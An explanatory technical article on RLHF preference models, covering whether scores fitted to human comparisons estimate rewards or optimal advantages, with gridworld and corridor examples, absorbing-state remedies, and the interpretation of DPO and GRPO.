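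In their other experiment, they trained GPT-J, a language model from 2021, to write less toxic text. SP3O did better than an online version of DPO and about as well as the remaining competitor, and its speed advantage grew with text length. A classifier compared single sentences by their own toxicity, without predicting what the language model would write next. That is closer to partial return than to the preference model the paper proposes, so neither experiment tests whether people judge as the formula assumes.

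### What raters believe the agent can do

Knox and Niekum, who helped propose the regret model, have since worked on an alternative. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the regret model's formula but replaces $A^*$ with $A^{\pi_b}$, the advantage under the policy $\pi_b$ that the rater imagines the agent will follow after training. If the rater imagines that the agent will follow the optimal policy, the two models are the same.

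Dandekar and colleagues' main example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If raters prefer it because they assume perfect driving, a trained car that sometimes swerves may go over the edge. A rater should therefore take the agent's limits into account. They define a rater's ideal belief about the agent as one that produces preferences, over a given set of pairs, that lead to the best policy training on those pairs can produce. If comparisons are unlimited and error-free and the agent can carry out the best policy, the ideal belief is that the agent will behave optimally, so the regret model is correct in that case.

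They also bound the loss in return from a wrong belief. If the rater's estimate of one action's value is off by $\delta$, the trained policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 1$, the bound is 100. The theorem assumes that raters compare single steps without error and that the policy is stored as a table. The proof also treats the values in the ideal belief as the trained agent's true values, which the definition of the ideal belief doesn't guarantee.

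An experiment in a gridworld of 7 by 7 cells, with a goal and two cliff cells, gives a sense of the practical cost. The agent took a random action some fraction of the time, and a simulated rater assumed a fraction that could be wrong. Dandekar and colleagues trained the agent with CPL and measured its average return:

| Rater assumes | Agent never slips | Slips 10% | Slips 30% | Slips 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
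| No slips | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the highest return in three of the four columns. Assuming a perfect agent lowered the return by at most about 1.1 points compared with the best belief in the same column, while assuming an agent that slips half the time lowered it by up to 4.5. In this small test, the regret model's assumption of a perfect agent was a fairly safe default.

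To test whether real people's beliefs affect their preferences, Dandekar and colleagues used simulated driving. One group first watched a car obey the law and overtake successfully, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. The clips in each pair showed the same route, one driven faster and the other more cautiously. After the experimenters removed people who failed attention checks and made the groups equal in size, 46 remained in each. Participants who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

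The experimenters counted only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The crash video may also have made people think about danger in general, whatever they believed about this car. But when asked what the car should learn, participants who saw the video wrote more negatively about its skills, according to ratings by GPT-4. The study supports the claim that raters' beliefs can affect their preferences, but it doesn't show what people believe without prompting.

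Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. They warn that a designer could influence raters' answers by hiding the agent's failures, so the clips should be a fair sample.

### What $g$ estimates under each model

If people compare single steps and the data are unlimited, $g$ matches one of the following, up to a constant:

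| People judge by | $g$ estimates |
|---|---|
| Partial return | $r(s,a)$ |
| Regret | $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ |
| Behaviour regret, for an agent following $\pi$ | $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s)$ |
| Reward plus the agent's likely future | $Q^\pi(s,a)$ |
| Advantage under the imagined policy $\pi_b$ | $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V^{\pi_b}(s)$ |

In the last three rows, acting greedily on $g$ means choosing the action that would be best if the agent then followed its previous policy, or the one the rater imagines. The resulting policy improves on that one but isn't necessarily optimal.

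The third and fourth rows also assume that all the segments come from one agent. Under behaviour regret, stepping right from cell 2 scores −5 for the coin-tosser and 0 for a perfect agent. A function of the state and action alone gives both agents the same score, which can only be a compromise between the two values. This is a reason to record the policies.

With longer segments, the SP3O model no longer gives each step a fixed score. If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, its total score for a segment equals the sum of $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$ over the segment, plus $V^\pi$ of the starting state. When both segments start in the same state, the $V^\pi$ term cancels and $g$ estimates $A^\pi$, the same kind of quantity as in the last row of the table.

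If $g$ is $A^\pi$, using it as a reward can work better than acting greedily on it. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping a reward with any potential, including $V^\pi$, preserves the optimal policies. Shaping the true reward with $V^\pi$ gives a reward whose average over next states is $A^\pi$. Training on $A^\pi$ therefore preserves the true reward's optimal policies if the designer uses the matching discount factor and the task is sure to end.

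A case study from Dandekar and colleagues shows the difference. A safe action brings 0, while a risky one leads to a state where the agent can choose to win or lose, say, 10 points. Suppose the rater imagines an agent that plays safe at the start and would choose wrongly 60% of the time in the risky state. The risky action is then worth −2, so $g$ is 0 for playing safe, −2 for taking the risk, 12 for the winning choice and −8 for the losing one. An agent acting greedily on $g$ plays safe and gets 0. An agent that trains on $g$ as a reward, and can learn to choose correctly, collects −2 + 12 = 10 by taking the risk and winning. An agent that goes on choosing wrongly 60% of the time gets −2 on average from the risk, so it learns to play safe. Knox and colleagues' conclusion that the reinforcement learning step is wasted therefore holds only if raters have the optimal policy in mind.

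## When using the learned function as a reward goes wrong

The zero-maximum theorem applies to the exact $A^*$, but a designer has only an estimate of it, and the usual loss doesn't constrain the highest estimate in each state to be 0. If all these maxima happen to be 0, an agent that uses the estimate as a reward behaves just like one that acts greedily on it, even where the estimate is wrong about which action is best. Otherwise, the two agents can behave very differently. In a short summary of their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues warn that the agent using the estimate as a reward can then perform "catastrophically" badly.

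### Errors that comparisons cannot reveal

More comparisons reduce some errors in $g$ but not others. If we add a pattern to the scores that changes every segment's total by the same amount, the loss stays the same, so no amount of data can show whether the pattern is there.

The simplest pattern of this kind is a constant $c$ added to every step, which Christiano and colleagues tried to remove by normalising the scores.

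A less obvious pattern can go undetected on a grid coloured like a chessboard if every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour. Adding $c$ to the reward for each step that starts on a black cell and subtracting $c$ for each step that starts on a white one doesn't change the total for a segment with an even number of steps, because half of them start on each colour. The pattern becomes detectable if segments have an odd number of steps, because those that start on black gain $c$ and those that start on white lose it. It also becomes detectable if the agent can bump into walls and stay in place, since a two-step segment with both bumps on a black cell gains $2c$.

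Skalse and colleagues point out that this kind of ambiguity matters only if functions that fit equally well lead to different outcomes in the intended use. The constant and the chessboard pattern don't affect acting greedily on $g$, because each adds the same amount to every action in a state. They may affect reinforcement learning, which adds up scores over time.

For example, suppose an agent on a white cell gets a reward of −1 per step and can leave by an exit one step away or by another exit two steps away in the opposite direction. The exact advantages total 0 for the near exit and −1 for the far one. If the chessboard pattern is present with $c = 1.5$, the near exit totals −1.5 and the far one totals −1 − 1.5 + 1.5 = −1, so an agent that uses these scores as a reward walks to the far exit. With only one exit, the pattern would do no harm, because all routes to it from a given cell would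 have an even number of steps or all would have an odd number, so the pattern would change their totals by the same amount.

### A constant that keeps the agent from finishing

In the corridor, adding 1.5 to every advantage gives these scores:

| Cell | $g$ of left | $g$ of right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

These scores fit comparisons of equal-length segments exactly as well as the true advantages do. The segment 1→2→3 now totals 3 and 3→2→1 totals −1, so the difference is still 4 and the predicted probability is still 0.98.

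An agent acting greedily on these scores walks right from every cell, as it should. An agent that uses them as a reward collects 4.5 by walking from cell 1 to the goal. If it bumps into the wall once before setting off, it collects 5, and after ten bumps it collects 9.5. Its total can grow without limit this way, so the best policy for this reward never reaches the goal.

We can work out exactly when this happens by looking at loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. As in the shortcut formula for regret, the state values cancel around a loop, so with deterministic transitions and no discounting the advantages add up to the loop's true return. In the corridor this is −1 per step: the bump in cell 1 scores −1, and the round trip 1→2→1 scores 0 − 2 = −2. With the constant, a loop of $n$ steps scores

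$$\sum_{\text{loop}} (A^* + c) = -n + nc = n(c - 1)$$

If $c$ is below 1, the agent loses points on every loop, so it takes the shortest route to the goal. If $c$ is above 1, it gains points on every loop, so it never finishes. Knox and colleagues (2022) describe the same reversal for a reward of −1 per step. If the fit happens to shift that reward to +1, the task changes from reaching the goal to avoiding it.

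How large the constant $c$ can be before the agent loops forever depends on the task. If the best loop has a true average reward of $\rho$ per step, this happens when $c$ exceeds $-\rho$. In the corridor, $\rho$ is −1, so $c$ must exceed 1. For the loop between two neighbouring coins in the gridworlds, $\rho$ is 0, so any positive constant keeps the agent there forever.

Only heavy discounting helps much. If the agent trains on $A^* + c$ in the corridor with a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises only from 1 to about 1.015.

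Normalising the scores to a mean of zero doesn't remove the danger either, because the mean depends on how the agent in the clips behaved. Suppose the clips cover the three cells equally and the agent in them steps left a fraction $p$ of the time. The three left moves have an average advantage of −5/3, so the mean over all steps is $-5p/3$ and normalising adds $5p/3$ to every score. If $p$ is 0.5, this adds 0.83 and the new agent still reaches the goal, but if $p$ is above 0.6, it adds more than 1 and the new agent never does. A designer who starts from clips of a poor agent could therefore create the problem by normalising.

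### A constant that makes the agent quit

A negative constant can do the opposite. Suppose an agent can either stay, for a reward of 0, or exit, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the task. Staying forever is best, so staying has an advantage of 0 and exiting has an advantage of −1. If the fit adds −0.5 to both, staying scores −0.5 and exiting scores −1.5.

An agent that acts greedily on these scores still stays, but one that uses them as a reward loses 0.5 each time it stays. After three steps it has lost as much as it would by exiting, and the losses keep growing, so its best policy is to exit at once. Without discounting, any negative constant has this effect. With discounting, staying forever loses $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is more than the 1.5 lost by exiting whenever $\gamma$ is above 2/3.

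Researchers had already seen both failures in imitation learning, which trains an agent to behave like an expert. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent's reward is based on the network's output. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that GAIL and related methods implicitly give the absorbing state a reward of zero. One common reward formula is positive in all other states, which favours long episodes, while another is negative in all of them, which favours short ones.

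*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested the effect of reward sign in several small gridworlds. Agents trained on positive rewards failed in every environment, always running until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where an episode could only end by completing the task. In an environment where episodes could end in several ways, agents trained on negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often than those trained on what the paper calls neutral rewards.

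### Fixing the score of the absorbing state

Removing the constant requires comparisons that include something whose score the designer already knows. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed using the absorbing state. The designer sets $g$ to 0 there and includes segments that end early, filling their remaining steps with stays in the absorbing state.

In the corridor, a rater might compare 3→goal→goal with 1→2→3. Neither segment contains a mistake, so a rater who judges by regret chooses each segment half the time. If every score outside the absorbing state includes an extra $c$, the first segment totals $c$ and the second totals $2c$. With $c = 1.5$, the formula predicts that the rater prefers the first segment only 18% of the time. The prediction matches the rater's choices only if $c$ is 0, so fitting to comparisons like this one pushes $c$ toward 0.

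The same pair also works if the rater judges by partial return. The true totals are then −1 and −2, so the rater prefers the first segment 73% of the time. The formula with the constant gives $\text{logistic}(1 - c)$, which again matches that rate only if $c$ is 0. So the designer can use this remedy without knowing how people judge.

The designer must assume that people assign no value to the time after a task ends. Knox and colleagues doubt that people always do. If finishing frees a robot to start another useful job, a rater may value an early finish more than the formula allows. They also acknowledge that setting any score to 0 adds knowledge about the task that the comparisons don't contain, so they do it only for the absorbing state. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes a method that learns the absorbing state's reward instead, but it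 requires expert demonstrations, which the designer of an RLHF system may not have.

Early endings help explain why the partial return model needed a second batch of comparisons in Knox and colleagues' delivery-van study. When they left out only the pairs in which a segment ended early, the partial return model's policy scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. Their regret-based method scored 0.999 on the same comparisons. The regret-based method can detect a harmful constant because a constant that changes the best policy also changes the segments' regret. These results come from single fits on one map, but in simulated comparisons on 100 random gridworlds, the partial return model also did worse without early endings, while the regret model was not noticeably affected.

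Knox and colleagues then tested the remedy in 2023 on the case where people judge by regret and the designer uses $g$ as a reward. They used 30 random gridworlds and segments of three random steps, and a program always labeled the segment with the lower regret as preferred. In one condition, they discarded any segment in which the episode ended before the last step and drew another. In the other, they kept these segments and filled the remaining steps with transitions from the absorbing state to itself. They fitted $g$ to training sets of several sizes, starting at 300 comparisons, and tested it both as a reward and by choosing the action with the highest $g$ in each state.

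Including the absorbing state significantly improved the agent that used $g$ as a reward at every number of comparisons except the smallest (p < 0.0007). The greedy agent hardly changed, with a significant difference only at 30,000 comparisons (p = 0.04). The paper's main text reports these results, which agree with the theory, but the caption of its chart swaps the two agents, probably by mistake.

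The experimenters also recorded the highest score in each state. Including the absorbing state brought these maxima closer to 0 at every size (p < 10⁻⁷), and the effect grew with the number of comparisons. The maxima still weren't exactly 0, because fixing the absorbing state removes only one constant that all the other states share. The theorem requires a maximum of 0 in each state separately, and each state's scores have their own errors.

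### How loops predict which agent does better

When errors differ from state to state, a designer can't predict what will happen from a single constant. Knox and colleagues instead looked at the loop with the highest total score. If that total is positive, an agent that uses $g$ as a reward can increase its score forever by repeating the loop, so it will avoid ending the task. If the total is negative, the agent's score would keep falling if it never ended the task, so it will end it. This holds for deterministic transitions without discounting. With random transitions, the equivalent quantity is the highest average score per step that any policy can sustain.

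Whether this bias helps or hurts depends on what the agent should do:

| Best loop under $g$ | The best policy ends the task | The best policy never ends the task |
|---|---|---|
| Positive total | Greedy choice does as well or better | Using $g$ as a reward does as well or better |
| Negative total | Using $g$ as a reward does as well or better | Greedy choice does as well or better |

This table follows Knox and colleagues' explanation. In both the 2023 and 2024 versions of their paper, their own table reverses all four entries, which contradicts the explanation next to it. The two examples above confirm the order given here. With a constant of 1.5 in the corridor, the best loop has positive reward and the agent should finish, but only the greedy agent does. With a constant of −0.5 in the task with an exit, the best loop has negative reward and the agent should stay, but again only the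 greedy agent does.

Using $g$ as a reward can also rescue an agent from errors that trap a greedy one. Suppose the estimates in the corridor are as follows:

| Cell | $g$ of left | $g$ of right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 |

The fit wrongly makes left look slightly better than right in cell 2, so a greedy agent steps right from cell 1, steps left from cell 2, and repeats this forever. An agent that uses $g$ as a reward loses 0.8 on each round trip but can reach the goal from cell 1 for a total of −0.9, so it learns to walk straight there.

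To test the hypothesis, Knox and colleagues used 90 gridworlds, each three or five cells high and one or two cells wide. In 30 of them, the best policy ended the task at either a success cell or a failure cell. In another 30, it always ended at the success cell. In the remaining 30, each ordinary cell gave a reward of +1 and the best policy never finished the task. They fitted $g$ to 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons between segments of one or two steps. The preferences came from a program that either always preferred the segment with lower regret or sometimes made errors. This gave 1,080 runs.

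The two ways of using $g$ performed equally well in 1,005 runs and differently in the other 75. In 73 of those 75, the difference was in the predicted direction. In the remaining two, both agents were nearly optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1.

The agreement is strong but not surprising. The prediction follows almost directly from how a reward-maximising agent behaves when the total reward around a loop is positive or negative, and the discount factor of 0.999 was close enough to 1 for the argument to hold approximately. The hypothesis also came from an analysis of 90 small gridworlds, apparently the same ones used to test it. The more informative result may be that the two agents differed in only 7% of the runs, although errors have little room to add up in gridworlds with at most ten cells.

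The hypothesis is also hard to use in advance. A designer has to find the best loop under $g$, which is easy on a grid of ten cells but not for a robot with continuous movements. The designer also has to know whether the agent should finish. Knox and colleagues say they have not worked out what determines the sign of the best loop, and they advise designers to be wary of relying on it.

### Forcing the maxima to zero

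If the problem is that the maxima are not 0, a designer could simply make them 0 by subtracting the highest score in each state from every score in that state:

$$g_{\text{shifted}}(s,a) = g(s,a) - \max_{a'} g(s,a')$$

This removes the constant of 1.5 from the corridor and restores the exact advantages. It also removes the chessboard pattern. Actions keep their order within each state, so a greedy agent behaves as before. By the zero-maximum theorem, an agent using the shifted scores as a reward is now guaranteed to behave the same way. Knox and colleagues checked this in 90 small gridworlds and found no difference between the two agents.

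The shift copies the greedy agent's mistakes along with its successes. In the example where the fit scored left above right in cell 2, shifting raises the scores of left in cell 2 and right in cell 1 to 0. Going back and forth between the two cells then gives a total reward of 0, while walking to the goal gives −0.1, so an agent that would have reached the goal without the shift now stays in the loop.

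### Why fixed-length episodes hide the problem

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step does no harm if all episodes last the same number of steps $T$, because each episode gains $Tc$ and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Suppose every episode in the corridor lasts ten steps, and an agent that reaches the goal stays there and keeps collecting $c$. With $c = 1.5$, an agent that walks straight to the goal from cell 1 collects 15, while an agent that bumps into the wall ten times collects 15 − 10 = 5. The agent has good reason to reach the goal because the bonus continues after it arrives.

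Potential-based shaping gives the same answer for tasks that go on forever with discounting. If every state has the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$, the bonus for each step is

$$\gamma \cdot \frac{-c}{1-\gamma} + \frac{c}{1-\gamma} = c$$

In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a form of shaping and can't change the best policy. But in a task that ends, the absorbing state must have a potential of 0, so the last step would need a bonus of $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$ to keep the best policy unchanged. With $c = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that bonus is 150, the discounted value of receiving 1.5 on every step forever. An ordinary fit gives only 1.5 on the last step, so the agent loses the other 148.5 by finishing.

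Researchers who study reward learning, including Christiano and colleagues in 2017, often use fixed-length episodes because they want human feedback to be the agent's only guidance. An episode that ends on success or failure gives the agent a hint about its goal. This hint can be large, according to the documentation for imitation, a software library for reward learning and imitation learning. In two common test tasks, driving a car up a mountain and balancing a pole on a cart, an algorithm only has to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. The documentation also cites a 2021 result in which GAIL reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations. By default, the library stops with an error if someone trains its reward-learning algorithms on episodes of varying length.

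*DERAIL* (2020) includes two test tasks that isolate the effect. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or it can step into a third state that ends the episode. The reward is +1 per step in one task and −1 per step in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is +1, while an algorithm with the opposite bias does the reverse. Testing on only one task could therefore make a biased algorithm look good.

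Fixed-length episodes are a sensible way to compare algorithms, but they don't remove the constant from $g$'s scores, so the bias returns when someone uses the same $g$ in a task that can end early. Good results in fixed-length tests are therefore weak evidence that $g$ is safe to use as a reward in such a task. Knox and colleagues suggest that poor performance in tasks of varying length may partly explain why researchers adopted fixed lengths. They ask researchers who fix episode lengths to explain what bias this introduces.

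### Which mistake costs more

A designer who doesn't know how people judge can mistakenly use an advantage function as a reward or act greedily on a reward. The corridor shows the consequences of each mistake. The table assumes that comparisons of equal-length segments are unlimited, so $g$ is exact except for the constant $c$, and that the agent starts in cell 1 and doesn't discount.

| People judge by | $g$ used as a reward | Acting greedily on $g$ |
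|---|---|---|
| Partial return, so $g = -1 + c$ for every move | Reaches the goal in 3 steps if $c < 1$, never if $c > 1$ | All moves tie, so the agent has no direction and takes 12 steps on average if it breaks ties at random |
| Regret, so $g = A^* + c$ | Reaches the goal in 3 steps if $c < 1$, never if $c > 1$ | Reaches the goal in 3 steps for any $c$ |

Using $g$ as a reward gives the same result whichever way people judge. Its only weakness here is the constant, which the absorbing-state remedy can remove. Acting greedily on $g$ isn't affected by the constant, but it fails if people judge by partial return. In that case, an agent that breaks ties by always choosing left never reaches the goal.

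People may also judge by a mixture of reward and optimal advantage, $g = (1-w)\,r + w A^*$, where $w$ is the weight on the advantage. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, $g$ equals the true reward plus the change in $wV^*$, so it is a shaped reward for any $w$. Using it as a reward therefore preserves the best policies if the task is sure to end, but acting greedily on it may not. In the earlier example, an agent can take 1 point now or wait one step and collect 2. Without discounting, taking the point scores $(1-w) - w = 1 - 2w$ and waiting scores 0, so the greedy agent waits only if $w$ is above one half. An agent that maximizes the total of $g$ waits for any $w$, because it collects $2 - 2w$ by waiting and only $1 - 2w$ by taking the point.

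An experiment in the 2022 paper also suggests that wrongly assuming partial return does less harm than wrongly assuming regret. On 100 random gridworlds, Knox and colleagues generated comparisons under one preference model and learned a reward under the other. The policies were better when the learner assumed partial return and the comparisons reflected regret than in the reverse case. However, the learner that assumed regret solved for an underlying reward instead of acting greedily, so the experiment didn't test greedy choice.

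The explicit shift is a poor choice whether people judge by partial return or by regret. If they judge by partial return, every move in the corridor has the same score, so subtracting the maximum turns all the scores into 0. Every policy then earns 0, including one that never reaches the goal. If they judge by regret, the shift makes the agent act greedily on $g$, which it could do without another round of reinforcement learning. In the 2024 version of their paper, Knox and colleagues write that the shift is defensible only if the designer is "highly confident" that people judge by regret. Because such a designer would do better to act greedily on $g$, they advise against using the shift in practice.

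The paper presents including the absorbing state as a way to avoid committing to either preference model. The drawback is an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task, because the remaining errors determine whether the best loop's total reward is positive or negative. The paper ends by warning against concluding that the partial return model is safe to trust, since this bias appears "frequently" even with the remedy. It considered this especially important in 2023 because RLHF was then the main method for making language models safe. An agent with such a bias might drag out a task or abandon it too early, although nobody who compared the clips wanted either.

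## Whether language-model training learns a reward or an advantage

An agent drags out or abandons a task because it adds up scores over many steps. Developers usually train language models on one reply at a time, so training never adds the scores of different replies together. Knox and colleagues, discussing chatbots such as ChatGPT and Sparrow, argued in 2023 that this practice makes little sense if $g$ is a reward but is correct if $g$ is an optimal advantage.

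Scores fitted to preferences play a smaller role in training now than they did in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to rewards for results that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a passed test in code. These are rewards by construction because they are not fitted to comparisons. Whether a learned score is a reward or an advantage still matters for tasks like counselling and creative writing, where no program can check the quality of a reply and preference scores remain useful.

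### Each reply as one action

Knox and colleagues treat the conversation as the task. The state is everything said so far, ending with the user's latest message. The action is the chatbot's whole reply, and the user's next message takes the conversation to a new state. In standard training, people compare two replies to the same prompt, a program fits $g$ to their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies with a high $g$. Training treats every turn as a separate task that ends with the reply, which amounts to a discount factor of 0:

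$$Q^*(s,a) = g(s,a) + 0 \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] = g(s,a)$$

If $g$ is a reward, this is strange, because rewards are meant to be added up over a task. Knox and colleagues call it "an unexplained decision". The comparisons can't justify it, because one-step segments contain no information about the discount factor if people judge by partial return.

Hejna and colleagues note that treating each reply separately avoids the noisy calculation of which earlier replies deserve credit for a later success. This gives developers a practical reason to do it, but does not explain why it should produce good conversations.

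Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix a program without saying what is wrong with it. The chatbot can guess at the fault or ask what happens when the program runs. With invented rewards and no discounting, the two replies compare like this:

| Reply | Reward now | Best total still to come | $Q^*$ | $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at the fault | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Ask what happens | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

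A chatbot that maximises the reward of each turn guesses and ends up with a total reward of at most 3, while one that maximises the advantage of each turn asks a question and can get 5. The second chatbot can ignore later turns without losing reward, because the advantage of a reply already includes their value. So if raters judge by regret, developers can train turn by turn and still get good conversations.

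The advantage reading also accounts for the scoring model's input, which includes the prompt and the reply but not the user's next message. A reward for conversation might well depend on that message, since the user may say thanks or complain, but the optimal advantage depends only on the state and the action, here the prompt and the reply.

Standard training is thus consistent with the advantage reading, but this is weak evidence that raters judge by advantage, because turn-by-turn training would also work well if most replies had little effect on later turns.

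### Choosing a reply and writing it

A chatbot can't score every possible reply and pick the best, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ replies of 100 tokens. OpenAI therefore had InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, choose one token at a time and trained it with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 0 for every token until the last, when it received $g$ for the whole reply.

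Knox and colleagues say that people often confuse the problem of choosing tokens with the conversation itself. The user does nothing while the chatbot writes, so choosing tokens is only a way of searching for a good action. The discount factor of 0 applies between turns. It would be useless between tokens, because only the last token would get any credit.

Reinforcement learning on tokens doesn't imply that $g$ is a reward, because if $g$ is an advantage, the same code gives the model that advantage after the last token. Knox and colleagues take no position on whether token-by-token reinforcement learning is the best way to search.

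### What comparisons of two replies leave open

When people compare two replies, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$, the predicted probability that they prefer $y_1$ depends only on $g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2)$, so any term $b(x)$ added to $g$ cancels. If the conversation ends after the reply, the optimal advantage is $r(x,y) - V^*(x)$, where $V^*(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The reward and the advantage therefore fit every comparison equally well, and collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish them.

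This leaves more freedom than the constant shift in control tasks. Clips of a robot pass through many states, so comparing them constrains the scores of different states relative to one another. Here both segments always start from the same prompt and stop after one action, so the scores for each prompt can be shifted by a different arbitrary amount.

In longer conversations, the reward and the advantage differ by more than this amount. In the example of the broken program, a rater who judges by the reward of the reply prefers the guess 88% of the time, while one who judges by regret prefers the question 88% of the time. Comparisons can therefore show whether people favour replies that help later in the conversation. However, as with points for progress in the corridor, a person's hidden reward might favour clarifying questions, so a preference for the question would have two explanations.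 $Q^*$ also predicts the same choices as $A^*$, because they differ only by $V^*(x)$, which is the same for both replies.

Comparing replies to different prompts could determine what the prompt-dependent amount is. Suppose the possible replies to an easy question have rewards of 5, 3 and 1, those to a hard question have rewards of 1, 0 and −4, and each conversation ends after the reply. A rater compares the middle reply to the easy question with the best reply to the hard one. A rater who judges by reward compares 3 with 1 and prefers the reply to the easy question 88% of the time, while one who judges by regret compares advantages of −2 and 0 and prefers the reply to the hard question 88% of the time.

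### The advantage inside DPO

Direct preference optimization has no free amount for each prompt. Hejna and colleagues derive it from CPL by assuming that the conversation ends after one reply and that both replies answer the same prompt. The regret model then compares $r(x,y_1) - V^*(x)$ with $r(x,y_2) - V^*(x)$. The two $V^*$ terms cancel, leaving the comparison of rewards that Rafailov and colleagues started from.

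The next step is to change what the policy maximises. CPL pays the policy for staying random, whereas DPO charges it for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The same algebra as for CPL gives the best policy:

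$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - V^*(x))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$V^*(x)$ is the most that any policy can get for this prompt after paying the penalty. It is also the normalising term $\beta \log Z(x)$ in Rafailov and colleagues' formula. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x) = A^*(x,y)$$

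So the log-ratio of the best policy to the reference model is an optimal advantage, for an agent that pays to depart from that model. Putting the log-ratio of the policy being trained into the usual cross-entropy loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \text{logistic}\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\Big)$$

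Suppose the reference model gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 2 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $V^*$ is 1.43, the best policy chooses the replies with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, and their advantages are 0.57 and −1.43. The better reply has a positive advantage because always giving it would incur a penalty of 0.69, and the reward minus the penalty would be 1.31, which is less than $V^*$. Adding 10 to both rewards would add 10 to $V^*$ and leave the policy and the advantages unchanged.

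Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, but strictly the log-ratio is a reward minus a value that depends on the prompt. It therefore measures how good a reply is for its prompt, and replies to two different prompts can have the same log-ratio even if their rewards are very different. DPO's success still isn't evidence that raters judge by regret, because in this one-step case raters who judge by partial return lead to the same loss.

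The equality holds for the best possible policy, which a trained model may not reach. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the derivation lets the policy be any function, while real training stops early, penalises large weights and uses a network of limited size. They tested this on a toy problem with three replies. With no extra restriction, DPO reached practically the same policy as reinforcement learning on the perfect reward. When they added the same weight penalty to both methods, the two policies differed more as the penalty grew.

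They also show what happens when a dataset has two replies for each prompt and a single label, as some public datasets do. The recorded preference is always 100%, and the policy that minimises the loss doesn't depend on the reference model. The implied advantage of the rejected reply goes to minus infinity, as it does in CPL when a rater always prefers the same action. So in a real model, the size of the log-ratio depends partly on when training stopped, and the order of two replies' log-ratios is more reliable than the gap between them.

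The same algebra works one token at a time. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the penalty applies at every token. Each token's log-ratio, times $\beta$, equals $Q^* - V^*$ for that token. These advantages add up to $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole reply, because a reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and others, 2024) sets out this reading. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) restates it for models that describe images, and uses it to put more weight on tokens that the model seems to predict from language patterns instead of from the picture. But people compare whole replies, so how the total divides among tokens depends on which replies share an opening and on how the network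 generalises. The later rewards in this $Q^*$ also all come from the same reply, so the token-level reading doesn't show that DPO takes the user's next message into account.

### Comparing each reply with its group

Methods that keep a separate scoring model can also make the prompt-dependent amount irrelevant. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a standard method, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training subtracts their average score from each reply's score, which cancels any amount that depends only on the prompt. Replies that score above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Baldo and colleagues use 32 prompts per training step, with 16 replies to each.

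This is what happens to the easy and the hard question:

| Question | Reply | $g$ is the reward | $g$ is the advantage | Minus the group's average, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Best | 5 | 0 | +2 |
| Easy | Middle | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Easy | Worst | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| Hard | Best | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Hard | Middle | 0 | −1 | +1 |
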